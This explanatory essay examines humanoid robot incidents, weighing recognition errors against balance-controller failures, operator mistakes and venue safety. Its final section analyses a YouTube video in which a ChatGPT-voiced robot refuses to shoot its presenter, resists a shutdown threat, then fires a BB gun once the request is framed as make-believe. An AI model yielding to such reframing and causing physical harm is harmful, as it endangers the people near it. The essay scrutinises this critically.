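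Neither experiment shows how often a humanoid would miss a person. Both used a simulated arm with no bystanders and measured whether it completed the task, which can fail for reasons other than recognition. Newer models may also cope better. But the problem remained in August 2026, when Fang Rui, who runs a humanoid training centre in Sichuan, told a reporter that many robots succeed almost every time in a fixed scene and much less often once the objects or surroundings change slightly. Fang blamed a shortage of training data, which such centres produce. The same article, 四川在线's *机器人会上“秀”绝活* (2026), also quotes Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, as saying that robots can see an object and still fail because they cannot correct the last few centimetres or millimetres by touch. A dropped cup is therefore weak evidence that the robot failed to recognise it.

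### What a 1% error rate means over a day

Error rates for single images can make a detector seem much safer than it is. A hypothetical shop robot might examine ten frames a second and miss a person in 1% of them. One missed frame does little harm, because the next frame arrives a tenth of a second later. Missing the same person in ten frames in a row is dangerous, because the robot's arm could be moving towards them for a full second before the detector registers them.

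If each miss were independent of the others, the chance of ten in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. At 500 encounters a day, each with one critical second, the shop could expect the first such run in about 550 trillion years.

Now suppose that one visitor in a hundred crouches to look at the robot's feet, and that the detector misses crouching people in every frame but always finds everyone else. It still misses a person in 1% of frames, so its published accuracy would be the same. But the chance of ten misses in a row is now 1%, and the robot fails to detect five visitors a day, or more than 1,800 a year.

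Real detectors fall between these extremes. If p is the chance of missing a person in the first frame, and r is the chance that one miss follows another, then

chance of ten misses in a row = p × r⁹

With p fixed at 1%, the result depends almost entirely on r:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss (r) | Chance of ten in a row | At 500 encounters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ | Once in 550 trillion years |
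| 50% | 0.002% | About once in 100 days |
| 90% | 0.39% | About two a day |
| 100% (persistent cause) | 1% | Five a day |

High values of r are more realistic for a person who stays put, because the pose, the light and the table in the way barely change in the tenth of a second between two images. Whatever caused the first miss is usually still there for the second.

A robot that fails to detect a visitor can injure them only if it also moves into the space where they are. If one in every thousand missed encounters ended in a collision, five misses a day would lead to one collision about every 200 days. A buyer should ask for results per encounter, with separate figures for children and for people who crouch or sit, because an average over all frames can hide the detector's failure to find almost anyone in one of these groups.

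A second sensor helps only if it fails under different conditions from the first. Another camera beside the first would probably miss the same crouching visitor, but a distance sensor can detect that something is there without recognising what it is. If the distance sensor missed 1% of encounters for reasons unrelated to posture, the robot would overlook a visitor about once every 20 days instead of five times a day. This calculation assumes that the robot uses both sensors while it moves, and performing robots may use neither. Sárosi found that recent research on the physical safety of humanoids emphasises collision avoidance that combines several types of sensor.

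### No confirmed injury from misclassification

No published investigation appears to have found that a humanoid injured someone because it misclassified a person or an object. When someone with direct knowledge of an injury has given a cause, it has usually been something else. In November 2025, for example, a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and knocked out four of her teeth. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report by the Chinese news weekly 中国新闻周刊.

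The clearest account of a robot that could not react comes from Linyi, in eastern China. In March 2026, four humanoids were performing on a shopping centre stage behind a safety line, and staff repeatedly warned people to keep back. Children crossed the line to touch the robots, and one robot's limb hit a boy during a martial arts sequence. According to 第一财经, the rental company told the press that a robot cannot break off a performance in time once it has received the command. If so, detecting the boy would have made no difference, because the robot could not have stopped in time.

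The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that misclassification is rare. The lawyer Luo Sikai told 第一财经 that traffic police issue a finding after a car accident, but that there is usually no trusted third party to do so after a robot accident. The law professor Zheng Fei told 人民日报 that companies hold the operating logs and that injured people struggle to obtain them. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court in September 2026 lets people ask a court to collect evidence they cannot get themselves, which could eventually make such records public.

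Courts can also settle a claim without examining the robot's sensors. In March 2024, a food delivery robot in a Chaozhou restaurant knocked down a running child under four. The court made the restaurant pay half the losses because the restaurant had not proved that it took adequate precautions and the child's guardian had also been careless. These findings don't explain why the robot failed to stop.

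Journalists sometimes guess that a robot failed to recognise a person. On 8 October 2026 a humanoid's arm hit the Colombian streamer Westcol on the back of the head during a live broadcast in Medellín. 快科技's *一人形机器人直播测试出意外* (2026) says that the robot was performing a dance written in advance and that it failed to detect the people nearby because its spatial perception was weak. The article gives no evidence that perception failed, and the claim is doubtful because a robot playing back a dance may not be trying to detect people at all.

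### Chengdu: a robot that left its path

On 3 February 2026, a humanoid robot performing in a shopping mall lobby in Chengdu, south-western China, collided with an elderly spectator, and both fell. 中国新闻周刊 reports that the robot, about 1.6 metres tall, suddenly left its preset path and moved towards the crowd. It also reports that the spectator, who was in the front row, could not get out of the way and was bruised, and that there was no barrier between the audience and the robot. Witnesses quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said the spectator ran into the approaching robot while trying to avoid it. The two accounts are compatible, since a person trying to escape can step the wrong way. The organisers stopped the show, and the robot's maker was not made public.

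Neither report mentions a camera, an obstacle sensor or any reaction by the robot to people. The words "preset path" suggest a scripted walk, and a robot following a script can leave its path without any recognition error. Its feet slip or land slightly off target, and the errors add up unless the program checks the robot's position against its surroundings. A robot that is 10 degrees off course will be nearly 90 centimetres to one side after walking five metres. This drift builds up gradually, so a wrong command or a loss of balance would better fit a sudden change of direction.

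OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* calls the collision a malfunction and files it under "Recognition/object detection". The entry comes from the same incident monitor that listed the Saratov robot as an attacker. Its text is AI-generated and gives no evidence for the category. The entry also covers the fall of Iron, a humanoid from the carmaker XPeng, on a stage in Shenzhen on 31 January. A robot can fall without having failed to recognise anything, so the category is of little use for counting recognition failures.

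### Shaanxi: a slap at the edge of the cordon

A video that first appeared on 21 March 2026 shows a humanoid robot hitting a young boy in the face during a dance show in Shaanxi province, northern China. According to Complex's *Humanoid Robot Accidentally Slaps Boy During Public Demo in China*, the robot was performing programmed kicks, spins and dance steps inside a cordoned-off area when it spun towards the edge with its arms outstretched and struck the boy. Its handlers rushed to pull it away, but it kept flailing while they held it. Complex believes the robot was a Unitree G1.

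Reports differ on the details. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot's Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026) dates the event to 21 March, though that may only be the date of the upload. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), in The Asia Business Daily, places what seems to be the same incident at a festival in Shanxi rather than the neighbouring province of Shaanxi. A database that relied on place names could easily count the incident twice.

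Nothing in these accounts shows that the robot was sensing people. Its behaviour after the blow suggests that it was not, because a program that monitored the space around it for people would normally have slowed or stopped the robot once several adults were holding on to it. This is not conclusive, since the robot might have detected them and had no instruction to stop, or its balance controller might have been resisting their pull. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) nevertheless states that the robot "failed to detect the child and continued its routine". The footage agrees that the robot continued, but "failed to detect" implies that a detector was running, and the AI-generated entry gives no evidence for that.

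If the robot was playing back a dance, the obvious fault is that the cordon was too close. A line on the floor protects spectators only if its distance from the robot is greater than the robot's arm's reach plus the distance the robot may drift or stumble. Better recognition would have helped only if the system had been set up to stop or change the dance when it detected a person.

### Xinjiang: the kick in the botanical garden

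The kick in Urumqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region, happened on 1 June 2026, during Children's Day celebrations at the botanical garden. The robot, probably a Unitree G1, was wearing a clown wig and performing martial arts moves close to a group of children. According to Lim, a boy leaned in during a spinning kick and the foot hit him in the abdomen. He crouched in pain but was not seriously injured. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* records that there were no clear barriers and that the exact cause of the kick "was not established".

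Reports disagree about who or what was controlling the robot. *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), on a Polish technology site, describes a programmed routine and a child who was within the robot's range at the wrong moment. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, reports the parents' complaint that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous. The article does not explain how the parents knew, though they may have seen someone with a remote control. Futurism also implies remote control without giving a source. A summary accompanying NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* refers to harm by "autonomous robots", but none of the accounts gives evidence that the robot itself selected the kick. The accounts of a programmed routine and a staff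 operator could both be true if the operator started a stored kick.

No account contains evidence that the robot was sensing the children. Kowal notes that the G1 belongs to a generation of robots with advanced systems for recognising their surroundings, but a robot can have such systems and still perform a routine that does not use them. The robot stepped back after the kick, and viewers joked that it looked ashamed. The step may have been the next move in the routine, an operator's command or a way of regaining balance, so it does not show that the robot detected the boy.

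The boy's parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026), so an official account of the cause may exist. Such an account could establish the cause by identifying the robot's mode at the time and whether that mode used data from its cameras or distance sensors.

### What "functioning as intended" means

In a subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, a comic piece for Vice, Prada (2026) writes that engineers said the robot in Xinjiang was functioning "as intended". The article names no engineers and doesn't mention the claim again, so the claim should not count as a statement by the maker or the venue. The claim could be accurate, but that would not show whether the robot was safe.

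A scripted kick would work as intended if the motors followed the stored movement, the robot kept its balance and the foot went where the program sent it. No step in the routine responds to spectators. The designers did not plan for a boy in the path of the foot, and the robot works as well with him there as it would in an empty room. The mistake was running the routine with children that close.

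For a remotely operated kick, the phrase would mean that the operator gave a command and the robot carried it out. That leaves open whether the operator could see the boy, how long the kick took to begin and whether the operator could still cancel it. The same applies when a robot copies a person's movements directly. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a G1 that kicked an engineer while imitating human motions, and presents the incident as an example of the risk that AI-driven robots will malfunction. But if a person kicked and the robot copied the kick accurately, the imitation system worked and the engineer was standing too close.

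The phrase would be false if the maker or the venue had promised that the robot would stop for people during a performance and it had not stopped. Only then would a recognition failure be a natural explanation. The next question would be whether the detector missed the boy, mislabelled him or found him too late for the robot to stop its leg.

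## When the robot moves suddenly

A humanoid can thrash or lunge at a spectator even if it has made no mistake in recognising people. In some of the best-known clips, the more likely cause is the whole-body controller, the program that coordinates the legs, waist and arms to keep the robot balanced as it moves. Simply lifting the robot's feet off the floor can put the controller in a situation it wasn't trained for.

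### How a controller learns to balance

Developers usually train a whole-body controller by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program scores every attempt. They do this in simulation, where falls do no damage. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), a paper on a humanoid for industrial safety work, reports training a controller for the Unitree G1 on 4,096 simulated robots at once. The simulator calculated the physics 200 times a second, and the controller issued new commands 50 times a second. According to Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, the controller for the company's Digit robot gets decades of simulated practice in three or four days.

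An untrained network issues nearly random commands, and the simulated robots collapse. The training program then adjusts the network so that commands followed by higher scores become more likely, and repeats this thousands of times. In *SafeGuard ASF*, a robot gains points for an upright posture and lifting its feet properly, and loses points for high torque, abrupt joint movements and sliding feet.

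Kyle Morgenstein, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in a webinar on such training that the largest penalty is for falling. Humanoids trained this way may take many small, quick steps to stay upright, which Morgenstein calls "drunken robot syndrome". None of these scores takes account of people nearby, so a step that prevents a fall earns the same score whether or not a child is standing in front of the robot.

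Morgenstein lists five inputs the controller needs: the body's velocity, its orientation, the angles and speeds of the joints, the controller's own last command, and an instruction such as a walking speed. Developers often supply the orientation as "projected gravity", the direction of down relative to the robot's body, which shifts when the robot leans. In simulated tests for *Workhorse* (2026), a system that trains humanoids to carry boxes, the robot fell in most attempts when the developers removed this signal.

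The list does not include whether the feet are touching the ground. In its account of teaching a humanoid to walk, Menlo Research gives that information only to the "critic", a second network that evaluates the attempts during training. The controller on the real robot has to infer contact from indirect signs. For example, when the motor pushes, a knee hardly moves if it is carrying the robot's weight but swings freely if the leg is lifted. In ordinary walking practice, at least one foot is nearly always on the floor.

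The controller's commands work only because the ground pushes back. Agility Robotics explains that the physics of a leg differ between when it swings through the air and when it is planted and transmits force to the rest of the robot. If a standing robot leans forward, its ankle motors press the toes into the floor, and the floor's resistance turns the body upright again. In training, this correction works often enough that the network learns to rely on it.

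The joints behave like springs, so the effect of a motor command also depends on whether the leg is carrying the robot's weight. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) set the spring stiffness on a G1 to 75, which in the usual units means 75 newton-metres of torque for each radian between the joint's current angle and its target. This fairly low value was chosen to avoid violent contact with chairs and stairs. To produce 30 newton-metres, the controller has to set a target 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, beyond the joint's current angle. On the ground, the robot's weight holds the knee nearly still, so the command acts as a push. In the air, the same command swings the leg towards the target.

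### With the feet off the ground

Suppose a robot hangs from a crane with its feet just above the floor. The strap tips it 5 degrees forward, and someone starts its controller with a command to stand still.

The controller receives the 5-degree lean reading and commands the usual correction, pressing the toes down. The feet are in the air, so they turn and the lean barely changes. A fiftieth of a second later, the readings show nearly the same lean, but with the ankles at an unusual angle, and the controller commands another correction. These readings resemble those from a robot that someone has shoved hard, and the controller is trained to respond to such a shove with a quick step forward.

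On the ground, the standing foot would absorb the recoil from that step, and the other foot would land ahead of the body and stop the fall. In the air, the recoil tips the torso further forward and the stepping foot never lands, so the larger lean leads to a larger step. A whole-body controller also uses the arms for balance, so they start to swing as well.

A simplified rule shows why the movements can grow so quickly:

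next lean = current lean × (1 − c)

Here c is the share of the lean that one correction removes. The values in the table are invented.

| Situation | c | Lean after 10 corrections (0.2 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Feet on the ground | 0.2 | 0.5° |
| Feet in the air, corrections have no effect | 0 | 5° |
| Feet in the air, recoil adds to the lean | −0.2 | 31° |

If the corrections have no effect, the controller keeps repeating them. If the recoil adds to the lean, the corrections grow until the motors reach their maximum torque or something breaks. A hanging robot also swings like a pendulum, so the lean keeps changing direction and the limbs lash back and forth. This thrashing is likely but not certain, since some networks may settle into an odd pose instead, and developers can include hanging robots in training.

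The corrections can fail without the controller detecting it. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), in *RAPT*, call this a silent failure, in which a network outside its training conditions keeps issuing commands as decisively as before. In their laboratory, a humanoid with a load that the simulation had not covered moved so fast that it nearly hit itself.

Researchers built a monitor that learns what a robot's sensor readings normally look like and raises an alarm when they differ too much from that pattern. Combined with a simple check for out-of-range readings, it detected 56 of 63 abnormal runs on a real G1, with one false alarm in 15 normal runs. Three older methods detected 18 at most. The monitor can trigger a stop or a controlled fall, but the tests covered only one robot over short periods.

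Robots often hang from cranes and frames because they might fall. *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) notes that researchers usually suspend a humanoid while it practises in the real world, and that the frame often drags the robot off balance. The equipment that prevents falls can therefore put the robot's controller in conditions it was not trained for.

Published instructions guard against this. The *FALCON Deployment Guide*, for a controller that runs on the G1 and another humanoid, tells users to make sure the robot's feet touch the ground before they start it. The Chinese maker Fourier tells users to put the robot into a simple standing mode and switch to the learned controller only once the robot is standing firmly on the ground.

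### The H1 on the crane

On 19 July 2025, Cix Liv posted a clip of a humanoid hanging from a crane and flailing so hard that the crane came down. Liv runs REK, a San Francisco company that stages robot fights with human pilots in virtual reality headsets. In it, a woman who is probably Amanda Watson, the company's technology chief, says she is sorry, and Liv asks what the team had run. Ngo (2025) reports in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* that the falling equipment narrowly missed the people nearby, and identifies the robot as a Unitree H1, which is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 47 kilograms.

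Liv gave the cause in a follow-up post: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". He advised against doing this. Futurism (2025) later reported that Liv gave the journalist Ashlee Vance a similar account, in which the robot could not rely on its usual means of staying stable. Dynamic Business describes a feedback loop in the balance system, which is the outlet's own inference from Liv's post but fits how such controllers work.

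There are good reasons to believe Liv. He was there, he blames his own team, and he describes the mistake that the FALCON instructions warn against. His question in the recording also suggests that someone else had started the program and that he did not know which program it was. But nobody outside the company appears to have examined the robot's logs, so the explanation rests on his word.

He also had a motive to attract attention. His original post asked people to make the clip go viral so he could pay for repairs, and his company sells robot fights as entertainment. Futurism's *I'm so sorry* says it is unclear whether the clip was a publicity stunt, and Ngo notes that nobody had independently verified it. Liv said afterwards that the robot could still walk, so the damage may have been modest.

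The technical explanation could be correct even if the incident was staged. Someone who wanted such a clip could have deliberately started the controller while the robot was in the air. The thrashing would still have the stated cause, but the claim that it was a mistake would be false.

News reports got some details wrong. Futurism misidentified the robot as a G1, a smaller model. Fox News called it DeREX instead of DeREK and placed the scene in a factory in China, perhaps because a similar clip from a Chinese factory had spread two months earlier.

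### The factory clip of May 2025

The earlier clip shows what appears to be another H1, attached to a frame, with two workers beside it. The robot suddenly flails its arms, and the workers dodge. One of them grabs the suspension gear, which the robot's movements had shifted, and switches the robot off. heise online's *Malfunction* reports that nobody was hurt and that the factory is unknown. The video is undated, and Unitree had not commented on whether it was authentic or what had happened, according to TechSpot.

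No one with direct knowledge has publicly given a cause. heise online says a coding error was probably to blame, and TechSpot says only that people suspect a software error. Although the robot was on a frame, Liv's explanation may not fully apply, because TechSpot describes it as walking forward while it flailed, which suggests its feet were reaching the floor. The frame may still have carried part of the robot's weight, which would have reduced its feet's grip and weakened every correction.

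A code error is plausible, because a very small one can make a well-trained controller fail. *Porting NVIDIA Sonic to the AgiBot X2 Ultra* (Chekuri, Mohammed and colleagues) describes transferring a controller to a new robot. The controller needs six numbers that describe the direction the robot should face. The software supplied the right numbers in the wrong order, and the simulated robot collapsed within four seconds. After the team corrected one line of code, the same controller completed the whole walk without further training. Automatic checks had missed the error for months because they compared the overall size of the numbers and ignored their order.

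The team spent weeks adjusting the physics and the motors before they found such errors, because the symptoms looked the same as those of a badly trained network. An outsider watching a video has even less information. "Probably a code error" is a reasonable guess about the factory robot, but a faulty sensor or an unsuitable controller would explain the footage just as well.

Unitree blamed other people's software after a G1 fell at the starting line of a half-marathon. According to TechSpot, the company said the person assisting the robot had not used Unitree's algorithms. That explanation may be true, but it also protects the company's reputation.

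### The festival lunge of February 2025

In February 2025, an H1 in a bright jacket moved abruptly towards people behind a barrier at a Chinese festival, and security staff pulled it back. It does not seem to have hurt anyone. Reports disagree about where this happened. The Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025) dates the footage to 9 February and places it in Tianjin, in the north, as do TechSpot and Oddity Central's *Humanoid Robot Appears to Attack Crowd at Popular Chinese Festival*. The robotics researchers Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska place it at a lantern festival in Taishan, in the far south, in an article republished by ScienceAlert, and Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) also names Taishan.

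Explanations of the cause differ as well:

| Source of the explanation | Stated cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers, as quoted by the Daily Mail | A "simple robot failure" in a robot that had passed safety tests | They were responsible for the event but named no faulty part |
| Unitree, as quoted by Oddity Central | Most likely a software setting or a faulty sensor | The maker may have had the robot's data but published none |
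| Popular Science | The robot failed to recognise part of the barrier, tripped over it and tried to regain its balance | A reading of the video |
| Strathearn and Sobolewska | AI was not the issue, because an operator steers an H1 with a handheld joystick | General knowledge of the model |

Several of these could be true together. An operator could have steered the robot too close to the barrier, its foot could have caught, and the balance controller could then have made it lurch. A two-legged robot that tips forward has to step forward to get its feet back under its body, and the more it tips, the faster it has to step. If a crowd is in front of the robot, these steps look like a charge at them. A controller that is penalized most heavily for falling will make the robot take those steps even if someone is in the way.

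This makes a stumble the simplest explanation, since it needs no unusual fault and accounts for both the speed and the direction of the movement. But it is still an interpretation of a short video. A wrong setting or a bad sensor reading could also have started the lurch, and Unitree reportedly said "most likely", which suggests that the company was not certain either.

Strathearn and Sobolewska are right that a joystick-controlled robot did not choose a victim, but the evidence does not establish that "AI was not the issue". Nobody has published which balance controller this H1 was running, so a learned network may have been moving the legs.

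### Copying a person's movements

In December 2025, a G1 robot kicked an engineer while imitating human motions. Imitation systems measure a person's pose, convert it to the robot's proportions and send it to a whole-body controller, which reproduces the pose while keeping the robot balanced. The person chooses the movements, but the robot makes them slightly later and from a different position.

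Press reports gave at least two causes for the incident. The OECD's monitor entry collects about 20 news reports, with AI-generated summaries. According to the summary of VnExpress International's report, a technical delay mistimed the movement. The summary of a report by the Taiwanese outlet 中時新聞網 says instead that the robot misjudged the distance. VnExpress's headline describes the victim as the robot's operator.

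A delay could cause such an accident. If the robot lags by 0.3 seconds, an operator who kicks and then steps forward at 1 metre a second will be 30 centimetres closer when the robot kicks. It is less plausible that the robot misjudged the distance, because a robot that only copies movements does not need to measure how far away anyone is, though the engineer may have misjudged it.

The robot almost immediately copied the engineer as he crouched in pain, according to a headline from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. This suggests that the copying itself was working, since a broken system would be unlikely to do that, though one with a short delay could. None of the summaries includes a statement of the cause from Unitree or the engineer, so both explanations remain unconfirmed.

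### Loss of control during performances

At a sports meeting at Xi'an Eurasia University in April 2026, a humanoid performing with students turned to one of them and pulled her into an embrace. Staff separated them, and she was not injured. Ticong (2026) reports two explanations in *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*. A university employee said that the AI program had malfunctioned and that the embrace was not part of the routine. The company that supplied the robot said that radio interference from several drones flying at the venue may have been the cause. Both denied that the scene was staged.

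Neither explanation is well established. The university did not own the robot, had returned it after the event, and said its statement reflected what it had understood at the time. The supplier knows the robot better but has an interest in blaming the venue. Interference can delay or block a command, so the robot might have missed an instruction to stop or turn. Interference is much less likely to change one command into a different valid one, such as an embrace. If it played a part, the robot could plausibly have carried out a stored gesture at the wrong time or in the wrong place.

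Gao Huan of Chongqing Normal University, who was not speaking for either party, thought faulty motion control, inaccurate execution or too few safeguards at the venue were more likely causes than "independent awareness". Gao thought it was more important to ask why the robot could still reach a person after it began behaving abnormally. That question can be answered even if the original fault is never found, because the answer depends on how far the robot was from the students and how quickly staff could intervene.

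Ticong also mentions a dancing robot at a restaurant in California that reportedly went haywire in March 2026 and sent plates and food flying. The article gives no cause and quotes nobody from the restaurant. The robot may have malfunctioned, as "haywire" implies, or it may have performed a dance that is harmless on an open floor too close to a table. An investigator could tell which by comparing its movements with a recording of the same dance in an empty space.

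### Sprinters that could not stop

In August 2026, during a practice run before the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a humanoid sprinted past the finish line without slowing down. It hit a padded wall, staggered rapidly backwards and fell, and sparks burst from its hip. The person who posted the clip wrote that the robot had run too fast to brake and had broken its waist. In another clip, Unitree's new "Superman" robot failed to slow down in time, hit an electrical box on a wall and fell over. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, could not independently confirm the first clip but considered it very likely real because there are recordings from several angles.

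"Too fast to brake" describes the crash without explaining it. The distance a runner needs to stop is

distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A robot that runs at 10 metres a second and slows by 3 metres a second every second needs almost 17 metres to stop. At half that speed, it would need about 4 metres. To brake at this rate, it also has to lean back by about 17 degrees and place its feet well ahead of its body, which is a different skill from sprinting.

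The track may therefore have been too short, the command to stop may have come too late, or the controller may have had little training in braking. No team has publicly said which explanation applies. Morgenstein describes how a colleague trained a four-legged robot to run at more than 5 metres a second by rewarding it for matching a requested speed and gradually raising that speed. This method teaches braking only if the requested speed also drops sharply during training. Competitors at the 2026 games had to complete their runs autonomously, so their programs had to include slowing down.

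OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* adds that other robots lost control or thrashed during the preparations. It attributes this to "technical failures", but the AI-generated summary does not specify what failed.

### What "unpredictable" means

A trained controller usually doesn't act at random, although people often call such robots unpredictable. Morgenstein explains that the network varies its commands at random during training, but the finished robot uses only the average, so identical readings produce identical commands. Surprises arise when the readings are unlike any that the developers tried, or when a small initial difference grows with every correction.

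Engineers can often work out the cause afterwards if they have the records. Munn and colleagues used a language model to analyse data from 16 real failures of a G1. Using only the robot's measurements of its own body, the model picked the right cause from 21 categories in 75% of them. The first diagnosis can still be wrong, even with good records. Chekuri and colleagues initially blamed nearly all of their robot's falls on a mismatch between two computer models of its feet, but withdrew that conclusion after finding that the numbers were in the wrong order. Agility Robotics' *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap With NVIDIA Isaac Lab* notes that when Digit loses its footing, it may be unable to distinguish a push from its feet slipping.

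The July 2025 incident is the best example of a movement that was surprising but explainable. An engineer who had read the instructions for a similar controller could have warned that starting it with the robot off the ground was dangerous, yet the people in the room were visibly shocked. Spectators at a festival or a university have far less information than that engineer. They cannot tell which controller is running, what its training covered or whether a foot is about to catch on a barrier, and a robot can look steady until a fraction of a second before it lurches.

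## The staged test in which a chatbot-driven robot fired a BB gun

In December 2025 the YouTube channel InsideAI published a video in which a humanoid robot repeatedly refuses to shoot the presenter with a BB gun, then shoots him in the chest. The channel presents the scene as a test of a chatbot's safety features. The main uncertainty is who or what decided to fire, since the robot did not stumble into anyone or lose its balance.

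### The video as an experiment

The fullest account is PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots*. The test appears about ten minutes into a video titled "ChatGPT in a real robot does what experts warned", in a section on military uses of AI. The presenter, named only in PC Gamer's account (as Jason Howell), talks to a robot called Max, whose words come from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. Scan 3XS, a computer and robotics supplier, provided the robot's body, which appears to be a Unitree G1, a model that costs about £21,000. A human helps to send commands but, according to PC Gamer, does not interfere with the AI's instructions.

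Howell first invites Max to shoot him, and the chatbot declines. He then threatens to turn off all AI, including Max, unless it shoots him, and it still does not agree. When he asks about its safety features, it answers that it "absolutely cannot" harm him. Howell then presents the request as make-believe, the chatbot agrees, and the robot raises the gun and fires. Lam (2025) reports in *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded* that the pellet startled Howell but did not injure him.

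The scene resembles a before-and-after experiment because the robot's response changes when the framing of the request does. But viewers see only one attempt, with the framings in one order, and the makers chose which attempt to publish.

Press reports of the scene differ in ways that affect its meaning. Lam calls the weapon a high-velocity BB gun, while Al Bawaba's *Man asks Robot to shoot him!* (2025) calls it low-powered, and neither gives a speed. Lam also describes the shutdown threat and the make-believe as a single change of tactics that made the robot comply. But in PC Gamer's transcript, the chatbot keeps declining through several more questions after the threat. The scene therefore does not support the idea that the robot fired to save itself.

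Most reports treated the shot as the chatbot's decision. NDTV's *YouTuber's AI Robot Safety Test Turns Shocking* says the experiment revealed how easily people can bypass AI safety protocols. The headline of Buckley's *ChatGPT gladly shoots a YouTuber, overriding safety protocols with minimal manipulation* also attributes an emotion to the chatbot. Both articles assume that the chatbot's agreement caused the arm to move.

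### From the spoken reply to the trigger

A chatbot can move a robot only if someone connects its output to the robot, commonly by having the model choose from a list of skills that people have written. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave each language model a written description of a hospital room and a list of 11 robot skills, such as going to a place or picking up an object. The model replied with a formatted command that named one skill and its target. On a real robot, a program would read that command and start the matching movement.

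Nobody has published such a list for Max, or said whether the chatbot produced formatted commands. Its reply to the last request was a brief agreement that named no movement. PC Gamer's description of the helper fits two arrangements. The chatbot may have written a command to fire, which the helper passed on unchanged, or the helper may have heard the agreement, taken it to mean "fire" and pressed a button. In the second case, the chatbot agreed to play a part, and the helper decided that this included firing a real shot.

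The arm's movement probably came from a stored routine or a remote operator. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models as direct controllers of real robot arms. The models could manipulate objects but were not precise or efficient enough to finish the tasks within a practical number of actions. Those tests came ten months after the InsideAI video, so it is unlikely that ChatGPT itself generated the movements needed to raise a pistol smoothly, aim it and squeeze the trigger.

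If the movement was stored, whoever recorded it had already decided where the gun would point, and hitting Howell's chest would depend on where he stood. At 2 metres, a 5-degree error in the arm's aim shifts the point of impact by about 17 centimetres, enough to hit the neck instead of the chest. NDTV quotes a viewer who thought the robot fired so quickly that it seemed to be waiting for the right prompt. A stored movement could explain that speed, but so could a helper starting the movement early or an editor cutting a pause.

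The motors had no part in the decision, since they only turn each joint towards its target.

A chatbot can nevertheless be connected directly to a weapon. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* that an engineer known as STS 3D built a rifle that aimed and fired in response to ChatGPT queries. InsideAI could have built something similar, so the chatbot could have selected the shot even with a helper present.

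### Records that could settle the question

Three explanations for the firing remain possible. The chatbot may have selected a firing command, it may have agreed to pretend and a person then started the movement, or the makers may have rehearsed or edited the sequence. Buckley reports that some viewers suspected editing because the video never shows Howell and the robot in the same frame. The robot could have raised the gun in one scene while someone else shot Howell in another. But separate camera shots are also normal when two cameras film a conversation, so their use here doesn't show that the scene was faked.

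Four kinds of record would help to separate these accounts:

| Record | If the chatbot selected the shot | If a person started the movement | If the makers rehearsed or edited the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs with times | A firing command in the chatbot's output just before the arm moves | Only the spoken reply, then a command from the helper's device | Gaps, or times that do not fit the footage |
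| Uncut footage of Howell, the robot and the helper | The helper only passes on a command | The helper picks the movement after the reply | A break between the reply and the shot, or another shooter |
| Every take | The same settings produce firing commands in other takes | The result varies with what the helper does | Failed attempts, or the same lines repeated |
| A harmless request that the chatbot accepts | The robot makes the harmless movement | The helper has to choose what "yes" means | The robot may have no suitable movement ready |

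The harmless request is the easiest of these to run and would also be useful in future demonstrations. Howell could ask Max to wave, with the gun unloaded. If the chatbot agreed and the arm still went through the shooting movement, then any agreement from the chatbot would trigger that movement, even if it had not chosen to shoot. If the robot waved, either the chatbot or the helper must have distinguished between the two requests, and the logs could show which.

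The number of takes matters because a rare result becomes likely if a film crew keeps trying. A chatbot that accepted the recast request 5% of the time would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of accepting it at least once in 20 takes. A clip of that one take would look the same as a clip of a chatbot that always accepted.

### Refusing and being unable to act

If the robot in the video fired the gun, the chatbot's earlier refusals did not prevent the shot a few moments later, whether the chatbot or the helper chose to fire. The robot was armed while the chatbot was refusing, and no account mentions anyone unloading the gun or locking the trigger. If someone off camera fired instead, the footage shows nothing about the robot, although it still follows from how such systems work that a spoken refusal does not physically prevent a shot.

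A language model produces text that fits the conversation, so the chatbot's claim that it "absolutely cannot" cause harm does not show what the robot could do. Nothing in the accounts suggests that the chatbot had inspected the gun, the motors or the helper's controls. Even if its training made it decline every request to shoot, the helper could still have started the movement.

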